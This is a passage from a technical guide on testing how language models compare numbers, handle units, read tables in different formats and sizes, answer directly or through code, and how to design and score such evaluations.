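Small error rates add up over many rows, as they do when a model copies a long list. If its errors are independent, a model that judges 99% of rows correctly gets all 20 rows of a table right only 82% of the time. A count can hide these errors, because wrongly including one row cancels out wrongly omitting another. The evaluator should ask for the list as well as the count. Yang and colleagues likewise told their critic to count a single missing row as an error.

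A model can give a wrong maximum or list without making a wrong comparison. In one case from *Beyond Linearization* (2026), a paper on table reasoning, the model was asked for the first departure date and answered with a date from the notes column. In another, two methods had to find the years when a football club had no shirt sponsor, and both included a period when National Express was the sponsor. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026) reports that its model failed on listing questions because it returned only the most salient match. To separate such errors from comparison errors, an evaluator can ask the model for the individual values, then ask it to compare the same values without the table.

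### Numbers without units

The best-known comparison error is choosing the smaller of two short decimals as the larger. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reports that it came up in July 2024, when a singer on a Chinese television show won with 13.8% of the votes against 13.11%, and some viewers claimed that 13.11 was larger. *Number Cookbook*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, shows GPT-4o making the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.9.

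Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error of judging 9.11 larger than 9.9 to tokenisation. If the tokeniser separates the digits on either side of the decimal point, the model may compare the last tokens, 11 and 9, and conclude that 9.11 is larger. This is unlikely to explain every comparison error. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on whole numbers below 1,000, each of which is a single token. When two numbers differed only in the hundreds digit, the model still chose wrongly 8% of the time. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's error with 9.8 and 9.11 depends on the format of the prompt. If that is right, tokenisation can't be the whole cause, because changing the words around the numbers needn't change how the tokeniser splits them.

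Newer models get the famous question right. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll on an AI company's website, all four models answered correctly, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. In another poll by Opper, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Ministral 14B were right and the older Llama 3.1 8B was wrong. These are single answers to a question that has circulated since 2024, so the models may have learned it. Kreitner and colleagues provide better evidence, with 500 problems per task and lists of two to five numbers, many of them nearly equal. Some of their results were:

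| Model | Reasoning | Largest or smallest | Sorting | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 98.8% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 99.8% | 99.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 99.4% | 95.6% | 76.0% |

The interval task is the closest to a threshold question. The model received a number and several lettered ranges, and had to reply with the letter of the right range. Without reasoning, DeepSeek v3.1 chose the wrong range nearly a fifth of the time, although it sorted almost every list correctly and so could evidently order such numbers. This is possibly because a model can write out a sorted list one number at a time, but must finish all the comparisons before it replies with a single letter. Kreitner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

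Ni found that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at least 90% accurate on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did, but that GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers.

Comparisons are also harder when the two numbers are written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models whether, for example, 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were always right when both numbers used the same notation. With mixed notation, GPT-4.1 was right 94.2% of the time, and seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time. When the numbers were within about 7% of each other, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to between 75% and 85%, even with several worked examples in the prompt.

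Yuchi and colleagues trained linear probes on the small models' internal states, and the probes identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, more often than the models' answers did. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has no internal record of which number is larger. Fine-tuning on 8,000 comparisons raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

### The quantity margin

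With units, the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki and colleagues, whose study of numbers and units as separate cues came up in the previous section, measure the closeness of a comparison by its quantity margin. This is the difference between the logarithms of the two quantities in a common unit:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units relative to a base unit. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For Arden's 1.92 GWh and Boyle's 1,875 MWh, with the megawatt-hour as the base unit and logarithms in base 10:

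margin = log 1.92 − log 1,875 + log 1,000 − log 1 = 0.283 − 3.273 + 3 − 0 = +0.010

Arden's energy use is larger by a factor of 10^0.010, or about 1.024.

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open models: the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The models had to say immediately which of two quantities was larger. The five unit settings were metric length, imperial length, metric mass, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and for mass. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

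Accuracy fell towards a margin of zero in all seven models, and the pattern held across the unit settings. In one set of 5,000 comparisons, the results were:

| Ratio of larger to smaller quantity | Size of margin | Accuracy, first quantity larger | Accuracy, second quantity larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1 to 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 92% | 93% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 87% | 88% |
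| Below 1.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 75% | 79% |

Even the closest group contains quantities that differ by more than half, so its average doesn't measure accuracy at a ratio of 1.024, where the models may do worse.

Other changes mattered less. When the models answered with A or B instead of writing out the quantity, accuracy in the closest group was 79% to 82%. Removing trailing zeros, so that 1.230 became 1.23, changed 1.7% of the affected answers. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system, and spelling out "centimetre" tended to help. Swapping the order of the two quantities changed Qwen3-4B-Base's choice in 6.1% of cases.

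### Conversion or separate cues

The fall in accuracy has at least two possible explanations. A model might convert both quantities to a common scale, but too imprecisely to tell close ones apart. Or it might skip the conversion and weigh the difference between the numbers against the difference between the units. Sasaki and colleagues favour the second explanation, cue combination.

For Arden and Boyle, the log difference between the numbers is log 1.92 − log 1,875 = −2.99, which points to Boyle. The log difference between the units is +3, which points to Arden. With equal weights the sum is +0.010 and the answer is correct. If the model gives the numbers just 1% more weight, the sum becomes −3.02 + 3 = −0.02 and the model answers Boyle. This error cannot occur with 2.4 GWh and 1.9 MWh, because the first quantity has both the larger number and the larger unit.

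To compare the two accounts, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one answer, using the average log-probability of the tokens in each. They then fitted simple regressions to predict this preference from different inputs, with 20,000 comparisons for fitting and 5,000 others for testing. An R² of 0 means that a regression predicts no better than the average would. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the results were:

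| Inputs to the regression | R², all pairs | R², close pairs (margin within 0.2 of zero) |
|---|---|---|
| True quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of the number difference and unit difference | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When two quantities are close in size, knowing only which number is larger and which unit is larger is enough to predict the model's preferred answer well. The actual difference between the quantities is almost no help in predicting it.

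This comparison is somewhat biased against the margin, because a linear regression has to predict nearly the same preference for every margin close to zero, whereas a sign can jump from one value to another. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with small neural networks, which can learn jumps. On close pairs, R² rose to 0.356 for the true margin and was 0.736 for the number and unit differences, a gap roughly half as large as with linear regression.

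Mixed metric and imperial lengths are an exception. On close pairs of these lengths, the signs had an R² of −0.060, about the same as the margin's −0.057. Adding rough information about the size of each difference to the signs raised their R² to 0.303, probably because some of these units are almost equal. A metre is only 9% longer than a yard, but the sign of the unit difference is the same as for a kilometre and a millimetre.

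To test whether the model uses these cues, Sasaki and colleagues changed its internal state, much as in the patching experiments on cell lookup. They trained a method to find the parts of that state that carry the number difference and the unit difference, then replaced them with the corresponding parts from other comparisons. For example, if the model is comparing 800 cm with 3 m, the researchers could insert the number difference from 5 cm and 2 m, which is +0.40, and the unit difference from 3 cm and 7 m, which is −2. The sum is −1.60, so the model should switch its answer from 800 cm to 3 m.

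Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When the researchers instead looked for the two quantities on a common scale and replaced those, the model gave the predicted answer 80.8% of the time on the same pairs of inputs and target answers. The eight-point difference is evidence that the model uses separate cues, although the common-scale result is also far above chance. The predictions also used the exact sum of the two differences, which equals the quantity margin, so the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on signs alone. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that exact computation and rougher cues may coexist in the model.

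### Models that reason before answering

The prompts in these experiments left no room for the model to write out a conversion. A model that reasons first can convert 1.92 GWh to 1,920 MWh and then compare two numbers with the same unit. Sasaki and colleagues give two examples from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted, and added that the second quantity was a tiny fraction of a millimetre. They report no accuracy for this model, so how often it converts correctly is unknown.

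Writing out the conversion should weaken the conflict between number and unit, but the model may then make the conversion errors described in the previous section. It may also have to compare decimals of different lengths, such as 45.97 and 46.431.

Results for numbers without units suggest that reasoning helps with comparisons, since every model in Kreitner and colleagues' test scored at least 99.8% on intervals with maximal reasoning. Ni's results, also for numbers without units, are more mixed. On numbers longer than the usual range, setting Gemini 3 to high reasoning raised its accuracy by 29 points on arithmetic and digit tasks, but only 9 points on a group of tasks that includes comparison, format conversion and rounding, and it used 21 times as many tokens. Evaluators should therefore test a model with the reasoning setting its users will have.

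### A grid of test pairs

A useful set of comparisons varies one property at a time:

| Property | Pairs to compare | Correct answers | What an error on the second pair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin size | 1.92 GWh and 190 MWh; 1.92 GWh and 1,875 MWh | 1.92 GWh; 1.92 GWh | Trouble with close quantities |
| Same or mixed units | 1,920 MWh and 1,875 MWh; 1.92 GWh and 1,875 MWh | 1,920 MWh; 1.92 GWh | Trouble with units rather than closeness |
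| Agreement of cues | 2 MWh and 1.9 GJ; 2 MWh and 27.3 GJ | 2 MWh; 27.3 GJ | Too much weight on the larger unit |
| Equal quantities | 1,920 MWh and 1,920 MWh; 1.92 GWh and 1,920 MWh | Equal; equal | The model treats a different form as a different quantity |
| Negative numbers | 3.2 and 1.5; −3.2 and −1.5 | 3.2; −1.5 | The model ignores the sign |
| Decimal length | 9.90 and 9.11; 9.9 and 9.11 | 9.90; 9.9 | The model treats 11 as larger than 9 |

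The pairs for testing cue agreement need units of similar size. If a quantity in gigawatt-hours has a larger number than one in megawatt-hours, it is more than 1,000 times as large, so every close pair in those two units has conflicting cues. A test that used only those units couldn't separate the effect of conflicting cues from the effect of closeness. Megawatt-hours and gigajoules work well, since 2 MWh is 7.2 GJ. In both of the pairs above, the larger quantity is about 3.8 times the smaller, but only in the second is the larger number paired with the smaller unit.

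If a test includes pairs of equal quantities, the prompt must allow the answer "equal". Every question should offer that option, even when the quantities differ, so that its presence doesn't give away the answer.

For negative numbers, "larger" is ambiguous, because some readers would call −3.2 the larger loss. "Which value is higher?" is clearer. The quantity margin also doesn't apply to zero or negative values, which have no logarithm, so the evaluator needs another measure of closeness, such as the difference divided by the larger absolute value. The grid should include zero, negative values and different decimal lengths as separate cases. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, found that models' numerical representations became less accurate with more decimal places and with a mixture of positive and negative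 values. They did not measure how often models gave wrong answers.

The evaluator should present every pair in both orders and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right. In a table, this means swapping the two rows. A model that always names the second quantity would score 50% on unequal pairs if the evaluator counted each question separately, but 0% if both answers had to be right. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar position bias in Llama-2-7B when their prompt contained one worked example. The model always chose the position that held the correct answer in the example, and it switched positions when they swapped the example's numbers.

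Each pair of quantities should appear both in a plain question and in a table. If a model correctly compares 1.92 GWh with 1,875 MWh in the plain question but answers incorrectly when given the table, it is probably misreading the table. If it gets both wrong, the comparison itself is the more likely cause.

### Rounding at a threshold

Rounding before a comparison can change the answer even when the model reads and converts every value correctly. Suppose the question is which plants used at least 1.9 GWh in 2025Q3. Arden used 1.92 GWh and Boyle used 1.875 GWh, so the correct answer is Arden alone. A model that first rounds both values to one decimal place gets 1.9 GWh for each and wrongly includes Boyle.

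If the question asks for plants that used more than 1.9 GWh, the correct answer is still Arden alone. The same rounding that wrongly included a second plant with "at least" now excludes both, because neither rounded value is above 1.9.

Only values near the threshold are at risk. If a model rounds to the nearest 0.1 GWh, an error is possible within 0.05 GWh of the threshold, here between 1.85 and 1.95 GWh. A random sample of rows may contain no such values, so the evaluator should add some deliberately. Five values are enough to separate rounding from a misread condition:

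| Recorded value | At least 1.9 GWh | At least 1.9 GWh, after rounding | More than 1.9 GWh | More than 1.9 GWh, after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 GWh | No | No | No | No |
| 1.875 GWh | No | Yes | No | No |
| 1.90 GWh | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1.92 GWh | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.96 GWh | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of matches | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

For "at least", a count of 4 suggests rounding, while a count of 2 suggests that the model treated the condition as "more than". For "more than", a count of 1 suggests rounding, while a count of 3 suggests that the model treated the condition as "at least". The evaluator can confirm which error occurred by checking the list of matching rows. If the cause is rounding, the evaluator can instruct the model to compare the recorded values and round only in the final answer, or have it run the filter in code.

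## Choosing the table, its format and the way of answering

A model's score on the same question can change depending on whether a filter is run in code, whether the values are real or invented, how long the table is, where the answer is in it, how the rows are ordered, and which format the model reads. An evaluator who doesn't control these factors can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or from the table.

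### Synthetic or real values

A public table may have been in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorised answer without reading the cell. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) argues that apparent skill with tables may partly be memorisation of public datasets. It cites evidence of this effect in datasets with meaningful column names or categories, which most tables that people ask about have.

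Checking for memorisation is difficult because a model may have learned from a table that it can't recite. A common test is to show the model some rows of a dataset and ask for the next ones. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied this test to Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and found that Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly while Llama-8B completed 5. On two other widely used datasets, Adult and Titanic, every model scored close to zero, although the paper's own method found signs that models had learned from them.

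Random synthetic values avoid the problem. If a program draws a six-digit number after the model's training has ended, the training data can't have included it as the value for that plant and quarter. A blind guess has a 1 in 900,000 chance of being right, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the table.

Random tables are less realistic than real accounts, where totals add up, figures are similar from one year to the next, and headers span several columns or refer to footnotes. Random tables have none of these features unless the evaluator builds them in. They may be too easy, because the headers are clean and neighbouring values look nothing alike, or too hard, because a model can't catch a misread figure by checking it against a total. They are good for testing whether a model can find and copy a cell, but not for estimating its error rate on company reports.

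A compromise is to keep a real table and change its values. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) does this with databases. It keeps the structure and the relationships between tables, and compares each original with its altered version. For example, a table could give Microsoft's 2018 revenue as $104,825 million instead of the published $110,360 million. A model that answers 110,360 has recalled the figure instead of reading it from the table. A table about an invented company could not expose this error. The evaluator also has to update every total that depends on the altered value, or the table will be inconsistent.

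### Table size

Many models get their data from tools, which are outside programs such as hotel-booking services that usually reply in JSON. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested how well 15 models answer questions about such replies. Most of the researchers work at IBM. They collected real replies from six services covering hotels, hotel rooms, car rental, airline seats, shoes and US company filings, and wrote a Python program for each of 50 question templates to compute the correct answers:

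| Type of question | Questions | Templates | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 580 | 14 | One value, such as the number of rooms of a given type |
| Filtering | 394 | 18 | All entries that meet a condition, such as hotels with free parking |
| Aggregation | 324 | 18 | A result calculated from several entries |

The 1,298 questions are less varied than their number suggests, because 352 of the 580 extractive ones concern hotel rooms.

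To measure the effect of length, Kate and colleagues merged records into JSON files of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the files grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. Two models could therefore score the same on short tables even if only one of them is usable on long ones.

Much of a long reply is irrelevant to the question. When the researchers removed the parts that the correct program did not need, the average reply shrank from about 61,000 characters to 5,100, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. They needed the correct program to decide what to remove, so these gains are an upper limit on what simplifying the input could achieve.

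Length does more damage to some questions than to others. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TABLEROUTE*, gave full tables to Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini and sorted the questions by the most demanding operation they required:

| Operation | Accuracy, up to 2,048 tokens | Accuracy, over 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values from a column | 78.5% | 68.7% |
| Filtering rows | 77.9% | 61.0% |
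| Aggregation, such as a count or sum | 74.7% | 44.9% |
| Arithmetic between values | 88.9% | 52.6% |

The short and long tables came with different questions, so the columns differ in more than table length. The arithmetic row is based on only about 100 examples. Still, an evaluator who tests only lookups on long tables will probably underestimate how badly the model does on totals.

Wang, Gan and Qi also examined 200 wrong answers for each of three table sizes and recorded the first thing that went wrong. Short tables had fewer than 4,000 tokens, long ones still fitted into the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), and massive ones did not:

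| First error | Short | Long | Massive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column, value, condition or operation | 44% | 31% | 52% |
| Wrong calculation | 24% | 28% | – |
| Relevant row, column or cell not found | 17% | 26% | – |
| Faulty program or faulty shortening of the table | 7% | 11% | 41% |
| Other | 8% | 4% | 7% |

These are shares of the errors, so a falling share doesn't mean that the error became rarer. If a model got 20% of short-table questions wrong and 40% of long-table ones, mistakes about columns and conditions would rise from 8.8% of all answers to 12.4%, even though their share of the errors fell from 44% to 31%. The dashes appear because a model has to use a program on a massive table, and the researchers counted a program's missed rows and wrong sums as program faults. They also drew the errors partly from different question-answering systems at each size, which could explain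 some of the differences.

### Answer position and row order

In their 80,000-token files, Kate and colleagues moved the record containing the answer through eight positions. Models tended to do better when the record came later in the file. Accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, found a similar pattern in newer models on a different task. Their tables contained faults such as missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats, and the model had to list every row with a fault that could change the answer to a question. For each of 60 questions, they kept these rows together and moved them from the front of the table to the back, leaving the contents and the correct answer unchanged. A list counted as complete only if it included every such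 row:

| Model | Direct, rows at front | Direct, rows at back | With code, rows at front | With code, rows at back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 68.9% | 72.2% |

The gains were statistically significant when the models inspected the table directly, but smaller and possibly due to chance when they could inspect it with Python.

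Spreading the faulty rows apart, with their average position held constant, also lowered the share of complete lists by 8 to 16 points in direct inspection, but by only 2 to 4 with code. The average share of faulty rows that the models found fell by less. For Qwen Plus in direct inspection, it fell from 81.8% to 77.0%, while the share of complete lists fell from 72.3% to 56.1%. A question that needs several scattered rows is therefore harder than one that needs the same number of adjacent rows, especially if a single omission makes the answer wrong.

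Later rows may benefit from being close to where the model starts its answer, rather than close to the question. Kate and colleagues put the question after the data in their direct prompts, so later rows were closer to both. Zhang, Fan and colleagues put the question before the table, so their later rows were further from the question but still closer to the start of the answer. Neither study tested this explanation by swapping the question and the table.

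An evaluator should place equal numbers of answers at the beginning, middle and end of the table. Shuffling the rows is a good way to do this as long as each row carries its own labels and the question doesn't depend on row order. Shuffling changes what "the row above" refers to, but not what "the previous quarter" refers to if the rows are dated.

Shuffling a table's rows can also help a model find more. Zhang, Fan and colleagues had Qwen Plus inspect each table five times and combined its lists. The combined list was complete for 78.7% of tables when each inspection used a new row order, and for 58.9% when all five used the original order. The effect on final answers was smaller and uncertain, with an accuracy of 64.9% with new orders and 60.7% with the original.

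### Format

Ahsan and colleagues wrote the same tables in three text formats and asked the same 700 questions about each. "Relaxed" scoring accepts a longer response if it contains the complete correct answer:

| Model and scoring | HTML | Markdown | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, exact match | 65.7% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2, exact match | 57.4% | 58.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, exact match | 51.1% | 46.6% | 48.4% |
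| Qwen3-30B, relaxed | 61.4% | 62.6% | 60.9% |

Format made almost no difference to the two stronger models. Under exact-match scoring, Qwen3-30B did nearly 5 points better with HTML than with Markdown, but under relaxed scoring it did better with Markdown. The format had mostly changed how the model worded its answers, so an evaluator using only exact-match scores would have misjudged how well it read each format.

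Questions about the grid itself gave a very different result. Across ten tasks, such as counting rows or listing the contents of a numbered row, GPT-5.2 averaged 90.4% with HTML, 73.1% with Markdown and 62.0% with LaTeX. On listing a numbered row, it scored 84.4%, 25.1% and 3.5%, respectively. HTML encloses every row and cell in its own tags, which may make them easier to count.

Other comparisons also find small or inconsistent effects on ordinary questions:

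- *LTEM* (2026) proposes a new version of Markdown and compares it with five other formats. On one set of questions, five models averaged 81.3% with the new format, about the same as with HTML, and 80.8% with CSV. On a harder set, the ranking of formats depended more on the data.
- In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications, HTML was best for most models, but Llama models did slightly better with Markdown, which took 42% fewer tokens.
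- *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark built on a government archive, compared HTML and Markdown for 11 agents. HTML was better for seven, including all those based on Gemini Pro models, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.
- *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found JSON better than Markdown and LaTeX for lookups but worse for questions that involve the order of several rows.

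Yang and colleagues also found little difference in referencing errors between JSON, Markdown and CSV. The largest effects appear when a format separates a value from the header or row label that the question uses, as in the tables that Ma and colleagues wrote out row by row and column by column. The main test should use the format that the real system supplies. A second format is a useful check, but scores for two models aren't comparable if one was given JSON and the other Markdown.

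### Direct answers or code

A model can read a table and reply, or it can write a program that extracts the answer. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes a component that always takes the second approach with long JSON replies. Kate and colleagues compared the two on all 1,298 questions. In both cases the prompt contained the full JSON, and the scores are for exact match after a clean-up of spaces, capitals, list order and rounding:

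| Model | Extractive: direct / code | Filtering: direct / code | Aggregation: direct / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94.8% / 65.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% | 59.6% / 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.4% / 72.6% | 44.4% / 63.7% | 46.0% / 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2% / 84.8% | 41.6% / 60.9% | 53.4% / 79.3% |
| Granite-3.3-8b | 85.7% / 42.6% | 15.7% / 18.3% | 35.5% / 31.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 30.9% / 78.3% | 0.0% / 60.4% | 58.3% / 88.6% |

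Direct answers were better than code on extractive questions for 10 of the 15 models. In the published scores, code was better on filtering for every model except Mixtral, and on aggregation for every model except Mixtral and Granite.

Part of the advantage of code comes from tidier output. GPT-oss-120b scored zero on filtering questions, probably because of the form of its answers, since it can't have misread every question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote an average of 1,044 characters on one set of questions whose correct answers averaged 6, and the study cut all responses off at 1,000 tokens. The five models that did better with code on extractive questions all scored below 50% when answering directly, which suggests that the form of their answers also lowered their scores.

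Step-by-step reasoning also changes how direct answers compare with code. When the prompt told the models to reason this way, and a looser score accepted any response that contained the answer, direct answers beat code on filtering for 8 of the 15 models and on aggregation for 10. Without that instruction, the numbers were 6 and 5. The looser score favors long responses, since a correct answer of "3" could appear anywhere in them, but the result makes it hard to say that code is always better for calculations.

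A schema, which lists the fields of a JSON file and their data types, helped mainly when models answered by writing code. It raised the code scores of 14 of the 15 models, by up to 13 points, and left the other unchanged. GPT-oss-120b reached 83.2% with a schema and code, the best overall score in the comparison. When models answered directly, the schema improved the scores of fewer than half of them.

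A schema can't replace the data, though. In one service's replies, the schema described each price as a string, meaning text, but did not reveal that every price began with "USD". A model that saw only the schema had no way to know that its program must remove those letters. Code was most accurate when the prompt contained the full reply, and a shortened reply with one example from each list was better than none. Python shows what can go wrong when a program looks for rooms under $112.89:

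```python
from decimal import Decimal

price, limit = "USD 99.50", "USD 112.89"

price < limit                                   # False: as text, "9" comes after "1"
int("".join(c for c in price if c.isdigit()))   # 9950: the decimal point is lost
Decimal(price.removeprefix("USD ")) < Decimal(limit.removeprefix("USD "))  # True
```

The study's prompt told models to remove non-numeric characters and convert the result to an integer. A model that followed this literally would turn 99.50 into 9950, which is 100 times too large. It is unknown how many errors this caused. Removing the letters also discards the currency, so a price in Indian rupees would look like one in dollars.

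All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may write better code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calling tools by writing code with calling them by filling in JSON. Code worked at least as well as JSON for 11 of 14 models, including all five from Anthropic and the three newest generations of GPT. The three exceptions were older GPT models. This is only indirect evidence, because the paper tested how models send requests, not how they read replies.

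Table size also affects the choice. Wang, Gan and Qi had their three models use a single method throughout. On mostly short Wikipedia tables, direct answers scored 75.2% and programs 64.6%. On a set of mostly long tables, direct answers scored 41.0% and programs 59.5%. A third method, where the model cuts the table down to the relevant part before reading it, scored 73.8% on the first set and 61.3% on the second. The full system, which chooses a method for each question and gives the model extra help matching the question to columns, scored 78.8% and 67.6%.

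### Errors that code removes and errors that survive

Zhang, Fan and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence on what code can fix. They asked questions about 154 faulty tables, then asked them again after people had corrected the faults or removed the rows that couldn't be corrected:

| Model | Faulty table, direct | Faulty table, code | Repaired table, direct | Repaired table, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
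| Qwen Plus | 16.2% | 46.8% | 29.2% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35.7% | 25.3% | 67.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 18.8% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 97.4% |

Using code, the models made almost no errors on repaired tables but got more than half of the answers wrong on the faulty originals. Marking the faulty cells raised the code scores by only 8 to 11 points, and those gains were statistically uncertain. The models could evidently do the calculation but often mishandled cells that weren't clean numbers.

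For the factory table, this suggests the following:

| Error | Effect of using code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | Removes it | The program divides 1,800 by 48,317.6 exactly |
| Row missed in a long scan | Removes it if the condition is right | The filter checks all 400 rows |
| Miscopied digits | Removes it if the program loads the file | 48317.6 never passes through the model |
| Wrong column | Doesn't remove it | The program adds up "Revenue, restated" instead of "Revenue, net" |
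| Unread unit | Doesn't remove it | The program returns 48317.6 as euros because it ignores the metadata |
| Text parsed as a number | Can introduce it | "1.92 GWh" and "1875 MWh" become 1.92 and 1875 |

Loading the file is important because some models instead type the values into the program and can miscopy them, as in the transcription tests by Haque and colleagues.

Choosing the wrong field is a particular risk in JSON, where several fields can have similar names. The hotel-room replies that Kate and colleagues used had separate fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", with different contents. Nesting causes a related error. One question asked where flight 1406 arrived, which was the first leg of a trip from Munich to Stockholm via Helsinki. The correct answer was Helsinki, but the model gave the arrival airport listed for the whole trip. A program that reads the outer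 field would make this mistake every time without raising an error. Almost all the code from GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet ran successfully, so their wrong answers came mostly from programs that ran but returned the wrong value.

Code does make such errors easier to diagnose. The program shows which column it read and any conversion it applied, so the evaluator should save the program with the answer.

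### A small factorial design

A factorial design tests every combination of several choices, so the evaluator can measure the effect of each one while the others stay balanced. For the factory table, a program can generate 25 tables with random revenue figures for each plant over four quarters, and then vary five things:

| Choice | Versions | What the contrast isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 rows (5 plants) or 400 rows (100 plants) | The effect of rows the question doesn't need |
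| Position | Arden's four rows at the start or at the end | The effect of where the answer is |
| Format | JSON or CSV | The effect of how the same data are written |
| Way of answering | Direct or code | The effect of using a program |
| Question | Arden's revenue in 2025Q3, or its total for four quarters | The effect of having to find and add four values |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations and 32 × 25 = 800 prompts. The large tables should contain all the rows of the small ones, so the answer key stays the same. In both formats, a note above the data should give the unit, and the program should load the same text that the model receives. Every question requires an answer in thousands of euros, which keeps unit conversion out of this part of the test.

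Each contrast compares 400 prompts with 400 others that differ in only one respect. If the two versions differ in correctness for 10% of the pairs, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.10 / 400) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The evaluator can also ask whether code helps more with totals than with lookups. That means comparing the effect of code in two groups of 200 pairs, which doubles the margin:

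1.96 × √(0.10 / 200 + 0.10 / 200) = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points

Both margins are somewhat too small because the same 25 tables appear in every combination, so one difficult table affects many pairs. The evaluator can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole tables to estimate the margin, much as Zhang, Fan and colleagues did. Adding new tables improves precision more than repeating prompts on the old ones.

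A smaller test can cover text and units. It uses the 25 tables with 20 rows and asks for the total energy use of all five plants in 2025Q3, in MWh. A note above each table says that energy is in MWh unless a cell gives another unit. Arden's cell then appears in three versions:

| Arden's energy | What a drop from the previous row suggests |
|---|---|
| 1920 | – |
| "1920 MWh" | Trouble turning text into a number |
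| "1.92 GWh" | Trouble with the unit prefix |

This adds 150 prompts (25 × 3 × 2, counting both direct answers and code), for a total of 950. If a model's code gives the right total for "1920 MWh" but a total 1,918.08 MWh too low for "1.92 GWh", the code has dropped the unit and treated 1.92 as MWh.

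## Scoring numeric answers

The test design in the previous section produces 950 responses, which a program has to score. The program's rules can accept a wrong answer, such as Boyle's revenue given as Arden's, or reject a correct one because of a comma.

### From response to verdict

A grader can work in six steps:

1. Extract the final answer from a fixed field, so that a number from the model's working can't take its place.
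2. Parse the number and the unit separately. The parser has to keep minus signs and recognise commas, scientific notation and accounting brackets, in which (39) means −39.
3. Convert the answer and the key to one unit with exact factors. If the answer has no unit, record that instead of guessing.
4. Apply the precision rule. If the question asks for the nearest hundred thousand euros, round the key to 48,300,000 and leave the model's answer alone.
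5. Compare the two amounts.
6. Record the kind of error as well as the verdict.

Small parsing errors can have large effects, as with the parser that rejected valid scientific notation. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, found another case in the official grader for MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports. When given a correct answer of −39 million, the grader removed the minus sign and compared 39 with a key of −39.

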